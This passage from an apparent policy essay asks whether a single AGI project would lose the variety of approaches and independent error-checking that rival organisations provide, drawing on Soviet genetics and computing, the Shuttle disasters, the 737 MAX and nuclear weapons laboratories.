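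Uncertain tests also make it harder to know when to abandon an approach. Oppenheimer handled this well even with a fairly clear result. The plutonium measurements were new and might have been misread, so he arranged to wind down part of the gun programme so that, for a month, the laboratory could return to it and lose no more than a month's work. An AI project could likewise keep the staff, code and models of a cancelled approach together until other researchers had repeated the disappointing result. It could also set the test in advance and have people outside the competing teams run it, so that a director who favoured one method could not make the test easier for it.

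### Sharing the expensive part

Nelson's argument depends on an approach being much cheaper to try than to finish. Pre-training a frontier model costs so much that even a national project might hesitate to do it in three different ways. In the fighter example, doubling the price of a prototype made a second one a bad investment.

A project could instead compare rival methods on small models and train only the most promising at full scale, which is close to what Nelson recommended. But a flaw may appear only in the full-sized system. Los Alamos had this problem with plutonium. The tiny early samples did not reveal that the gun design would fail, because the fault came from producing plutonium in quantity in reactors.

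The cheaper stages are easier to duplicate. If private firms adapted a central body's pre-trained model, as Hadshar and Davidson suggest, each could try a different way of making it safe. MacAskill's plan would allow more separation, since its contractors could each train their own models.

Sharing one pre-trained model limits the benefit of having the companies try different approaches. Suppose each of five companies would have a 40 per cent chance of solving alignment with its own model, and 30 per cent of pre-trained models contain a flaw that later training cannot repair. A company that starts from an unflawed model then has a 57 per cent chance.

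| Arrangement | Chance that at least one company succeeds |
|---|---|
| One company with one model | 40% |
| Five companies sharing one model | 69% |
| Five companies divided between two models | 85% |
| Five companies with a model each | 92% |

Companies that share one pre-trained model cannot do better than 70 per cent, however many there are, because in the other 30 per cent of cases they all inherit the same flaw, as the maize hybrids of 1970 did. A second pre-trained model brings most of the benefit of five, provided the two are different enough to fail independently. Two models with the same design and training data probably would not fail independently.

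The central body's safety tests would also be a single point of failure if every company's models had to pass them before release and nobody else had the access to check the results. The project would probably have to support safety methods that customers cannot see, for instance by reserving some of its computing power for teams whose methods it did not expect to use.

A project can also be divided more permanently. The United States founded a second nuclear weapons laboratory after the war, and independent teams at CERN run separate experiments on the same accelerator. An AGI project could have two laboratories with separate directors, budgets and pre-trained models, while one board decided when either could train a more powerful system. It would still be a unified project, and the board could slow both laboratories without negotiating with a competitor. But the board could also close one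 laboratory to save money, most easily when the other had seemed to be doing well for a long time. To prevent that, the founding governments could guarantee each laboratory's budget for a fixed number of years and require more than the board's vote to close it.

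## State programmes that settled on one approach: Soviet genetics and computing

A government that guarantees a laboratory's budget can later withdraw its support. In the 1920s the Soviet Union funded one of the strongest schools of genetics in the world, and in 1948 it banned the subject. About twenty years later it chose an American design for its main family of computers over the designs of its own engineers. Officials made the choice in both cases, partly through terror in genetics and through committees in computing, whereas the researchers in Zollman's models agree too early without anyone forcing them to.

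### Lysenko's rise

Nikolai Vavilov, who led Soviet plant science, travelled to about 50 countries to collect seeds for breeders. When the British geneticist William Bateson visited him in 1925, Vavilov's organisation had 400 research stations and around 20,000 workers, according to *Human genetics in troubled times and places*. The state paid for this work and at first let geneticists argue freely. Several of them worked in the United States or Germany, and foreign geneticists came to the Soviet Union.

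The agronomist Trofim Lysenko became famous for vernalisation, chilling the seeds of winter cereals so that farmers could sow them in spring. He claimed that this would greatly increase yields and that plants would pass the change on to their offspring. Geneticists already knew that the second claim was false. In 1929, four leading plant scientists called vernalisation promising but advised testing it thoroughly first (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019, *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*). In 1931, the authorities ordered farms to adopt it anyway.

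The Soviet Union desperately needed food. Stalin had forced peasants into collective farms, which damaged agriculture, and about six million people died in the famine of 1932–33. Geneticists said they needed four or five years to produce a new crop variety, while Lysenko promised to do it in two or three years.

By 1935 vernalisation had proved too laborious to be practical and sometimes harmful, because fewer of the treated seeds germinated. Lysenko blamed enemies, which appealed to Stalin. Between 1936 and 1938 the state shot 12 of the 52 members of the national agricultural academy, and Lysenko became its president. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died of starvation in prison in 1943. Even so, universities kept teaching genetics, and biologists kept criticising Lysenko in public.

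### The session of August 1948

After another famine, Stalin gave Lysenko 200 grams of seed from a branching variety of wheat. Lysenko promised to get 15,000 kilograms per hectare from it, about 20 times the usual yield. In October 1947, as criticism grew, he wrote to Stalin asking for administrative measures against geneticists. Stalin replied four days later that "the future belongs to Michurin", the late fruit breeder whose name Lysenko had used for his own doctrine.

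The following summer, about 700 people met at the agricultural academy from 31 July to 7 August, and Lysenko gave a speech that Stalin had reviewed. Only eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. After Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report, three of the eight recanted immediately and four more did so later. The geneticist Joseph Rapoport refused, and the party expelled him. He could not return to science for about ten years.

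In autumn 1948 alone, universities and colleges dismissed 127 teachers, including 66 professors. Several thousand people eventually lost their jobs or senior positions. Officials destroyed textbooks and the mutant strains that geneticists used in experiments. In 1950 further meetings condemned leading work in physiology, cell biology and microbiology.

The universities, institutes and breeding stations remained separate, but a single authority could dismiss staff at any of them, so having many organisations preserved little variety.

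Some scientists survived by pretending to support Lysenko. Pavel Luk'ianenko, a former student of Vavilov, had bred a high-yielding wheat by genetic methods but told the session that his work followed Lysenko's doctrine. deJong-Lambert and Krementsov (2017), in *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1*, take his later success as evidence that the campaign was less thorough than historians had thought. Vavilov's brother Sergei, a physicist and president of the separate Academy of Sciences, wrote in his diary, "Everything is so sad and shameful," but publicly endorsed Lysenko. In return, the party let him carry out the academy's purge himself, so the academy lost fewer people than the universities did.

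### How genetics came back

Stalin died in 1953, but his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, also came to support Lysenko. In 1955 more than 300 scientists signed a letter to the Central Committee demanding an end to Lysenko's domination of biology. The signatories included the physicists Lev Landau and Igor Tamm and leaders of the nuclear and space programmes. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy but remained Khrushchev's adviser, and criticising him was still unsafe.

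Over the next two years geneticists got laboratories inside the physics institutes of the Academy of Sciences, beyond the reach of Lysenko's allies in agriculture. The state fully restored genetics to teaching and research only after the party removed Khrushchev in October 1964. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the 1948 session, went on to run the agricultural academy until 1978.

### The damage to farming

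Historians agree that the ban devastated Soviet genetics, but they disagree about how much it reduced harvests. *The consequences of political dictatorship for Russian science* (Soyfer, 2001) says that vernalisation failed to increase yields and that Lysenko began falsifying his results to hide this. *Getting Started on Lysenkoism* (Young, 1978) summarises a more forgiving study by the biologists Richard Lewontin and Richard Levins, whose figures for wheat yields show no clear harm from Lysenko's influence. Young and the two biologists were Marxists who disliked Western writers using the affair as a warning against mixing science with ideology. But Young also mentions an estimate that Lysenko's method of planting in clusters wasted a billion roubles.

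These findings are compatible, because a useless method can waste a lot of money without lowering the average yield. Yields also depended on the weather, the war and collectivisation, so they are a poor test of any one theory. They also don't show what better crops geneticists might have bred if they had kept their jobs. Wheat may be an especially misleading example, since Luk'ianenko managed to keep improving it.

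### Choosing a computer

By the mid-1960s, 26 Soviet institutes and design bureaus were developing computers and their parts. The machines were mostly incompatible. The BESM-6 used six bits to store a character and the Minsk-32 used seven, so moving programs and data between them was difficult. Such variety may help engineers find a good design, but it inconveniences users. The government therefore asked for a single family of compatible machines, later called the Unified System, with speeds from 10,000 to a million operations per second.

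Engineers could have extended a domestic design, most obviously the Ural family that Bashir Rameev had developed in Penza. They could also have followed IBM's System/360, a family of compatible computers announced in 1964, or similar machines from Britain's ICL and Germany's Siemens.

In January 1967 a commission under the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn recommended IBM's architecture, meaning the instructions and data formats on which programs depend. Adopting it would let Soviet users run software that IBM had already written. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, by a later chief designer of the series, support was almost unanimous and no one proposed an alternative.

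Malinovsky (2010) reports more resistance in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, including from Viktor Glushkov, who ran the cybernetics institute in Kiev and opposed the recommendation. Glushkov and Rameev wrote to the responsible ministry that October, warning that a design from 1963–64 would be obsolete in the 1970s and that copying it would waste what Soviet engineers had learned. Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the BESM-6, objected to the whole idea of a compatible family. He expected large and small computers to do different kinds of work, so he saw no need to move programs between them.

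IBM's supporters had a strong practical argument. V. K. Levin, who led the preliminary design, writes in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that nobody in the Soviet Union had seriously tried to write the operating systems and other basic software such a family needed. Ordinary Soviet bookshops, however, sold translations of IBM's manuals. In 1969 Dorodnitsyn told a state committee that Soviet software was roughly at the level American software had reached in 1960.

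That year Rameev, by then a deputy chief designer, proposed switching to ICL's system, and a deputy minister, M. K. Sulim, supported him. ICL had offered documentation and help, while an American embargo prevented IBM from selling to the Soviet Union. Their opponents replied that IBM's software was better and that engineers had already prepared many documents and negotiated the plan with allied countries. In December the minister and his advisers decided to stay with IBM's system. Rameev and Sulim left for other posts, but neither was imprisoned or forced to recant.

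The participants still disagree about what happened. Malinovsky lists Dorodnitsyn among the specialists whom officials ignored, but the other two accounts say he chaired the commission that recommended IBM. Levin calls the quarrel over ICL minor because its machines were so similar to IBM's. The official deliberations may not have been decisive. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, says a senior Academy of Sciences official had leaked the decision to follow IBM about ten years earlier, before the commission met.

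### What the Soviet bloc gained and lost

The first machine in the family passed its tests in 1971. Computers designed in Minsk, Yerevan, Moscow and East Germany could now run the same programs, and their tape and disk drives followed international standards. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) judged the family backward compared with Western and Japanese machines but of considerable technological, political and economic importance.

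The Unified System also had serious faults. In *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, Levin defends the choice of IBM but admits that the machines were not reliable enough and that the organisations building them coordinated badly. The fastest models were repeatedly late. The systems could not serve a significant number of users at separate screens until 1985–87, by which time personal computers were arriving.

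Malinovsky is much harsher. He says that most of the 13,000 machines no longer worked by the 1980s, and he believes that the Ural family would have led to a more advanced system. That belief is hard to judge, because he concedes that the Urals had little software. Poor workmanship might have spoiled any domestic design too, since the same industry would have had to manufacture it.

Copying causes a delay however good the factories are, because the copier cannot start until the original exists and then needs time to obtain, study and reproduce it. IBM's first System/360 computers appeared in 1965, six years before the first compatible Soviet machine. Copying can still help a country that is further behind than that, as the Soviet Union was in software by Dorodnitsyn's estimate, but it can never put the country ahead. Changing course also becomes harder as customers accumulate programs that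 run only on compatible machines.

The Unified System did not eliminate every alternative. Factories kept making the BESM-6 into the 1980s, and Levin praises a separate Soviet line, the PS-2000, for succeeding at high-performance computing where the Unified System had stalled.

### Physics and the race to the Moon

Soviet physicists nearly shared the geneticists' fate. Party ideologists planned a meeting to condemn quantum physics and relativity, and Borinskaya and colleagues say that only the military importance of nuclear research prevented it. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Officials could blame a poor harvest on saboteurs or the weather, but they needed physicists whose theories would produce a working bomb.

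The bomb programme also relied on copying. Its first bomb followed an American design obtained by spies, but in 1951 it tested a bomb of its own design. A bomb works whether or not it resembles anyone else's, so the physicists could start from the American design and then abandon it. The Unified System's engineers had less freedom, because their machines were valuable largely for their compatibility with IBM's.

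The Soviet attempt to land people on the Moon suffered from too little unity. In 1964, three years after President Kennedy had committed the United States to a landing, the Soviet government assigned the landing to Sergei Korolev's design bureau and a flight around the Moon to Vladimir Chelomei's. Valentin Glushko, the leading designer of rocket engines, disagreed with Korolev about fuel and would not build engines for Korolev's Moon rocket, so Korolev turned to a bureau that made aircraft engines. The rocket's first stage had 30 engines. Its builders never test-fired the complete stage on the ground, and all four launches failed.

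NASA, in contrast, had a single budget for Apollo and the authority to settle technical disputes. It compared several ways of reaching the Moon and in 1962 chose one that many of its engineers had initially dismissed. NASA had other advantages too, since the Soviet programme started later, had less money and lost Korolev in 1966. But the case shows that rival organisations can split scarce resources without giving a country several real chances of success. In Kitcher's model, the same problem arises when an approach needs a critical mass of workers.

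| Soviet programme | Treatment of dissenters | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics in the 1920s | Free to argue | Useful crops and the respect of foreign scientists | Among the world's best |
| Genetics after 1948 | Dismissal and forced recantation | Agreement with Lysenko | About 16 years of official suppression |
| Nuclear physics | Protection because of the bomb | An explosion | A bomb in 1949 |
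| Unified System | Overruled, then moved to other jobs | Compatibility with IBM | Useful computers, years behind |
| Moon landing | Rival designers kept their own bureaus | A landing | Failure |

The state was the only important funder in every case, so having one funder cannot by itself explain the failures. Punishing dissenters explains much of what happened to genetics, because it removed the people who would have pointed out that Lysenko's methods didn't work, but it does not explain the lag in computing. A clear test protected physics, but the Moon programme had an equally clear test and still failed.

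Five examples cannot show how often a state with one programme will choose badly, especially when one of them is famous for being so disastrous. In *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko*, Siegelbaum considers the outcome in genetics less typical of Soviet science than people often assume.

### Would a democratic project be different?

Lysenko's career is weak evidence about what a democratic AGI project would do, because democracies do not normally imprison scientists for their theories. A researcher who lost an argument inside such a project could also complain to a newspaper or move to a university.

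The computer decision is a closer comparison, because it involved no terror and most of the reasons for it were sensible. An AGI project might standardise on today's leading training method because its staff already knew it and had years of software for it. Governments could then build industries around the choice, as Bulgaria did when it began constructing 14 factories for the Unified System. A critic who later found a serious flaw would have to argue against that investment as well as the method.

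A democratic project could also be secret, making it harder for critics to publish their evidence. Soviet geneticists found shelter in physics institutes whose leaders the state could not easily do without. Critics of a unified project would need a similar refuge, such as outside laboratories with their own budgets and access to the project's models.

AI safety would probably not have the protection that physics had. Managers would notice a false theory of how to make AI more capable, because their systems would stop improving, but a flawed alignment method can pass its tests. When failures appeared, managers could blame them on careless users or a badly run test, much as Lysenko blamed his failures on enemies.

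Soviet biologists recovered partly because genetics had continued abroad. A project run by a coalition of democracies would leave developers in China and elsewhere to pursue other methods, whereas a worldwide monopoly would not. But foreign competition corrects a mistake only if officials are willing to learn from it. Foreign geneticists had criticised Lysenko since the 1930s, and Soviet officials dismissed their science as bourgeois. An American government that saw AI as a contest with China might be just as slow to accept that a Chinese laboratory had found a better way to make AI safe.

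## How agencies come to accept danger: normalised deviance and groupthink

The Soviet state silenced geneticists who knew that Lysenko was wrong. Nobody threatened the engineers at NASA, yet the agency twice kept flying the Space Shuttle with a known fault until it destroyed the vehicle. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia disintegrated during re-entry on 1 February 2003. All seven people aboard each shuttle died.

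The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the first accident in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She identified what she called the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a known departure from safe practice because nothing has yet gone wrong. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, she also wrote most of the chapter of the official Columbia report that compares the two accidents.

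### The damaged seals

The Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were stacks of steel cases. A rubber O-ring sealed each joint, with a second ring behind it as a backup. Neither NASA nor the contractor, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced what happened instead. The table gives depths in thousandths of an inch, and each ring was about 280 thousandths thick.

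| Date | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Under test pressure, the joint bent open instead of closing | Thiokol expected no significant problem and kept the design |
| November 1981 | On the second flight, gas burned 53 into a primary ring | Nobody reported it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| December 1982 | The backup might not seal once the joint had bent | NASA reclassified the joint as a single point of failure, then waived its rule requiring a backup |
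| February 1984 | Gas damaged primary rings in two joints | They accepted the risk, because they calculated that damage could not exceed 90, and a ring with 95 missing had sealed in the laboratory |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, gas passed two primary rings between cases and heated a backup | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 171 and never sealed | The booster manager imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

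At first, any damage to the O-rings broke the design rules. After 1984, engineers expected some damage, so finding it seemed to confirm their calculations. The ring that lost 0.171 inches showed that the calculations were incomplete, because they assumed that the primary ring would seal. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, attributed the damage to a weak leak test of that joint and did not think it cast doubt on the others.

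The leak test itself contributed to the damage. Technicians pumped air between the two rings, and the air blew holes in the putty that shielded them. During launch, hot gas shot through the holes. In the first nine flights, engineers found only one damaged ring in the joints between cases. After NASA raised the test pressure, more than half of flights had damage there. NASA and Thiokol knew about this effect but kept the higher pressure to make sure the rings sealed.

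In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although Thiokol's engineers were still working on a solution. Brian Russell, who had drafted the request, told the Commission that he did it "because I was asked to do it". On 23 January, five days before Challenger launched, an entry in the system marked the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called a mistake.

### The night before the launch

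On 27 January forecasters predicted a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) for the launch. The rings had been at 53°F (12°C) in the coldest previous launch, and gas had left thick black soot behind them. That evening Thiokol's engineers told NASA by telephone that they would not recommend launching below 53°F.

Their evidence was worrying but incomplete. In a laboratory test at 50°F, a squeezed ring had not sprung back after ten minutes. At 75°F it had lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds, yet Shuttles had flown safely at that temperature. Roger Boisjoly, one of the two engineers who argued hardest against launching, could not quantify the danger. Someone also pointed out that gas had passed a ring on a flight at 75°F.

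The managers looked for a pattern only among flights with damaged rings, and found none. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen a link between damage and temperature. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about one in 300.

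George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected to a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch and said the limit might delay the flight until April. Thiokol asked for a five-minute break, and the break lasted half an hour. During the break, a senior Thiokol manager told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers then reversed the recommendation.

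Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready. That night he felt he had to prove that they would fail, but he could not. When a Marshall manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed with the new recommendation, nobody spoke. The two most senior officials in the launch decision never heard about the argument. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

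According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission believed that managers knew or should have known about the danger and failed to act or to tell their superiors. Vaughan saw less wrongdoing. NASA's rules let engineers classify a fault as an acceptable risk if they justified it with data, and they did so before each flight. In *System Effects* she explains that each launch decision made sense to the people making it, because the Shuttle was experimental and something unexpected happened on every mission. The same demand for data counted against Boisjoly on the night before the Challenger launch.

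Some later writers have changed the meaning of Vaughan's term. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Self evaluation tool* applies it to people who consciously violate engineering limits without suffering consequences.

Vaughan is mostly right that the engineers followed the rules, but Marshall should have told higher-level officials about the launch constraint, and it failed to enter the 1981 damage in its tracking system. Still, most of the reclassification took place openly, in signed documents, so punishing rule-breakers would not have prevented it. An AI developer could make the same mistake if, after incidents like the testing breaches of 2026, it treated each one that did little harm as evidence that the next would be harmless too.

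### Foam on the wing

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found a similar history behind the second accident. Foam insulated the Shuttle's external fuel tank, and NASA's design rules required that none of it come off during launch. On Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris damaged the heat-shielding tiles so badly that technicians had to replace more than 300. Shuttles came back from later flights with an average of 143 dents, and NASA came to regard the repairs as routine maintenance. Its staff called the problem "in-family", meaning they had seen it before and believed they understood it.

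Some of the largest pieces came from a foam ramp near the front of the tank. Cameras recorded foam loss from this ramp on seven of the 72 flights with usable pictures. Nobody noticed two of the seven until the board ordered a search after the accident. After the first known case, in 1983, NASA repaired the tiles and marked the problem as closed without correcting the cause.

In October 2002 a piece of foam from the ramp hit one of the boosters. Managers gave this incident a lower status than the earlier ones they knew about, and twice postponed the deadline for explaining it, the second time to a date after Columbia's next flight. On that flight, foam from the same ramp made a hole in the left wing, and hot gas entered through it during the return to Earth. NASA had never tested what such a piece would do to the front edge of a wing.

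Thiokol's engineers had written increasingly alarmed memos about the O-rings, but the board found no similar record of concern about foam. Better protection for dissenters might therefore not have helped before Columbia's last launch, because few people seem to have been worried. During the flight, some engineers raised concerns, but the managers believed foam could not seriously damage the vehicle.

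The board concluded that three weaknesses from 1986 had returned. NASA worried too little about departures from expected performance, its safety staff stayed silent, and managers were under pressure to keep to the schedule. After Challenger, the agency had set up a safety office at headquarters but did not give it the direct authority over safety that the Rogers Commission had recommended. Over the following years it cut safety staff to save money, and one person held three safety posts. The remaining safety engineers depended on the programme they were supposed to supervise. Board member Steven Wallace said, "It didn't get fixed last time," according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster*.

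The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected the renewed vigilance after its own report to fade as well, as it does in many large organisations.

### Groupthink and its critics

The psychologist Irving Janis had proposed another explanation for disastrous decisions in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). After studying failures such as the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, he argued that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. He thought this was most likely when the group was isolated, its members had similar backgrounds, its leader promoted a favourite option, and it had no methodical way to decide. Stress made it worse, especially if members had little hope of finding a better option than the leader's.

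Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members of the group feel invulnerable and assume that their cause is moral. They explain away warnings and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, mistake silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who dissents. Some take it on themselves to shield the group from unwelcome information.

The Challenger teleconference had some of these symptoms. Hardy's remark put pressure on Thiokol, nobody objected at the end, and the managers did not pass on the dispute. But 34 people in three places took part, many did not know each other, and several engineers argued openly against the launch. Groupthink at a single meeting also cannot explain why NASA had flown with damaged seals for four years before it.

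Experiments have given little support to the idea that cohesion causes groupthink. In 1977 Matie Flowers found that groups with a leader who pushed one solution considered fewer facts and proposed fewer solutions, but that cohesive groups did no worse than others. In 1994 Brian Mullen and colleagues combined the results of several experiments and found that cohesion led to worse decisions when it came from members liking one another, but to better ones when it came from commitment to the task.

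Philip Tetlock and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 1992 review of historical cases. They found that poor procedures and leadership predicted the symptoms of groupthink, while cohesion and stress did not. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller objected in 1993 that much of the evidence for the theory came from looking back at well-known fiascos. Anyone who knows that a decision failed can easily find signs of bad discussion beforehand, but the same signs may be present in decisions that succeeded.

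The part of groupthink theory about leadership has held up best. The director of a unified AGI project or the head of a competing lab could act on it by hearing the safety teams' opinions before giving their own. Having several organisations would help only if their leaders favoured different options.

### One vehicle for everyone

In 1982 President Reagan made the Shuttle the country's main launcher for civilian and national security missions. NASA planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990, but the nine it flew in 1985 strained its staff and equipment. According to the Rogers Commission, NASA's efforts to honour commitments to customers may sometimes have obscured engineers' concerns. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* repeats the Commission's warning that relying on one launch system had created "relentless pressure" to fly more often.

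The Shuttle is an awkward precedent for people who hope that a unified AGI project would find it easier to stop. It competed with Europe's Ariane rocket for commercial satellites but had little competition at home, and much of the pressure to fly came from customers all waiting for the same vehicle. By 2003 the pressure came from the International Space Station, because only the Shuttle could carry the large modules still on the ground. Managers had scheduled one of them for launch in February 2004.

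Each accident also stopped Shuttle flights for years.

| Accident | Shuttle's return to flight | Time without a Shuttle flight | Other ways to launch American astronauts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January 1986 | 29 September 1988 | 32 months | None |
| 1 February 2003 | 26 July 2005 | Almost 30 months | Russia's Soyuz |

BTW Media reports that the 2005 flight also lost a large piece of foam, which led to another pause and more redesign. The next Shuttle did not fly until July 2006. Meanwhile, Soyuz capsules took crews to the station, but the large modules had to wait for the Shuttle.

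After Challenger, NASA and the Defense Department moved many satellites to other rockets. They raised the planned number of Titan IV rockets from 10 to 23, and more than 20 communications satellites went to commercial launchers. But a backup is not always ready when needed. A Titan and a Delta, two of the older American rockets, also failed in the spring of 1986.

By 2024 NASA had a better backup for its crews, because ten years earlier it had hired both Boeing and SpaceX to build capsules. In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner carried Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the station for a test flight of about eight days. Several thrusters failed on the way, and helium leaked from the propulsion system. Boeing thought the capsule could bring them home safely, but in August NASA decided not to take the risk. Starliner landed safely without a crew in September, and the astronauts came back in a SpaceX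 capsule in March 2025.

SpaceX's capsule let NASA overrule Boeing without stranding the astronauts, although they had to stay in orbit for about nine months. SpaceX did not need to find the fault in Boeing's spacecraft to provide this option. Columbia's crew had no alternative of a different design. The rescue that the board later considered would have used another Shuttle, Atlantis, whose tank had the same kind of foam.

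If a unified AI project stopped training its next system, people could keep using the last one, so a pause might disrupt them less than grounding a spacecraft disrupted NASA's customers. But if a system that hospitals and armies already depended on had a flaw, managers would be under heavy pressure to keep the system in use. A second system would then help only if it did not share the flaw.

### A rival did not save the 737 MAX

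Competition can create the same pressure as monopoly. In December 2010 Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. The following July American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus aircraft. Boeing quickly decided to put new engines on its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, which would have taken longer.

The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, which made that sensor a single point of failure. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. The pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS.

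A faulty sensor reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and all 189 people on board died. Boeing began work on a correction, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the aircraft keep flying with new instructions for pilots. The FAA estimated that without a correction there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed, killing 157 people.

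Boeing and the FAA, like NASA, allowed flights to continue with a known fault while engineers worked on a remedy. But Vaughan's account of people following the rules fits the 737 MAX less well. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The FAA had also delegated much of the aircraft's certification work to Boeing's own staff.

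So rivalry with Airbus helped cause the failure, but having several organisations limited the damage. China's regulator grounded the MAX two days before the FAA did. Air travel continued during the American grounding, which lasted until November 2020, because airlines could fly other aircraft. Rival AI labs might likewise rush one another into accepting a fault, but they might also make it easier for customers to give up the faulty system.

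### Are some accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that good management cannot prevent every disaster. He was responding to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several small failures combined in a way the operators did not understand. Perrow thought such accidents were inevitable in systems that are both complex, so failures can interact unexpectedly, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene.

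Perrow also thought that no organisation could manage both properties well, because complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgement, while tight coupling requires everyone to follow central orders immediately. He concluded that society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, disagreed after studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. These high-reliability organisations did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. On an aircraft carrier, officers normally give orders through a strict hierarchy, but during busy flight operations, authority moves to whoever has the relevant expertise. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing. The crews also train constantly and try to catch small errors before they grow.

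Both theories are hard to test, because a supporter of normal accident theory can call any safe organisation lucky, and the Berkeley researchers chose organisations that already had good safety records. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared the two theories using near-accidents with American nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow's. La Porte thought the theories complemented each other more than they conflicted.

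Perrow did not count Challenger as a normal accident, because engineers understood the fault and had warned about it. The Shuttle losses are therefore better evidence that organisations can ignore known dangers than that some dangers are unforeseeable. An AGI project could face both problems.

The US Navy and American air traffic control have no domestic competitors, so a monopoly can be very reliable. But their staff repeat similar tasks thousands of times and usually discover their mistakes quickly. The Shuttle had flown only 24 times before Challenger's last launch, and had repeatedly survived the fault that destroyed Challenger. A project that trained a few unprecedented AI systems would have even less experience to learn from.

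### Which safeguards need another organisation?

The Columbia board recommended that NASA have an independent technical authority, which can refuse to waive a safety rule and is not responsible for cost or schedule. Such an authority does not require a competing developer. The US Navy has had something similar inside a single organisation since it lost the submarine Thresher in 1963. Its SUBSAFE programme certifies that submarines can keep water out and recover from flooding, and the Navy has never lost a certified submarine.

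The safety authority has to stay independent, however, and NASA's managers weakened the agency's safety staff when money was short. In a unified AGI project, a legislature or another outside body could protect that independence by funding the authority and appointing its head. This would require a second organisation, but it would not need to train AI systems.

Dissenters also need protection from outside. Thiokol demoted Allan McDonald, who had opposed the launch while at Kennedy Space Center, and reinstated him after members of Congress threatened the company's contracts. Boisjoly testified about the teleconference, was shunned at work and left the company. Laws can protect people like them whether there is one AGI project or several, but an engineer who can move to a rival also has less to lose by speaking up. Someone who quit a unified project might have to give up working on the most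 advanced systems.

Of the three safeguards, a second supplier depends most on having more than one developer. A unified project could run two laboratories that built separate systems, as some arrangements described earlier would allow, but it would have to fund both well enough to keep a working alternative ready. In 2014 NASA awarded contracts worth up to $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX. Ten years later, it needed SpaceX to bring home astronauts who had flown out on Boeing's spacecraft.

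## Whether rival organisations catch each other's errors

A second organisation is useful as a backup, and would be more useful if it could also find the first one's mistakes before they did harm. Critics of a unified AGI project fear that nobody outside it would have the skill to do this.

A useful checker needs a motive to look for faults and report them, the skill to recognise them, and access to the evidence. It also needs independence, because a checker that relies on the developer for money or permission may keep quiet about a fault, and one that shares the developer's assumptions may not notice it.

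Strength in one of these does not make up for weakness in another. Suppose a checker has a 90 per cent chance of looking for a particular fault and a 90 per cent chance of recognising it, but only a 10 per cent chance of seeing the evidence. It will find the fault about 8 per cent of the time.

### Two laboratories for one arsenal

The physicist Edward Teller left Los Alamos in 1951, frustrated with its progress on the hydrogen bomb, and lobbied for a rival laboratory. The US government opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in September 1952. The government owned and paid for both, so the country still had one weapons programme, but with two groups of designers.

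At first Los Alamos and Livermore competed more than they checked each other's work. In March 1954 Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute very little. Fallout harmed people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Livermore was 18 months old and busy with its own designs, one of which fizzled in the same series of tests.

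Review became more important after the United States held its last nuclear test in September 1992, because designers could no longer settle disagreements by testing a weapon. Each laboratory now reports every year on whether its weapons are still safe and reliable. Federal law requires a "red team", which includes experts from the other laboratories, to challenge that report. Los Alamos and Livermore also separately assess each other's weapons.

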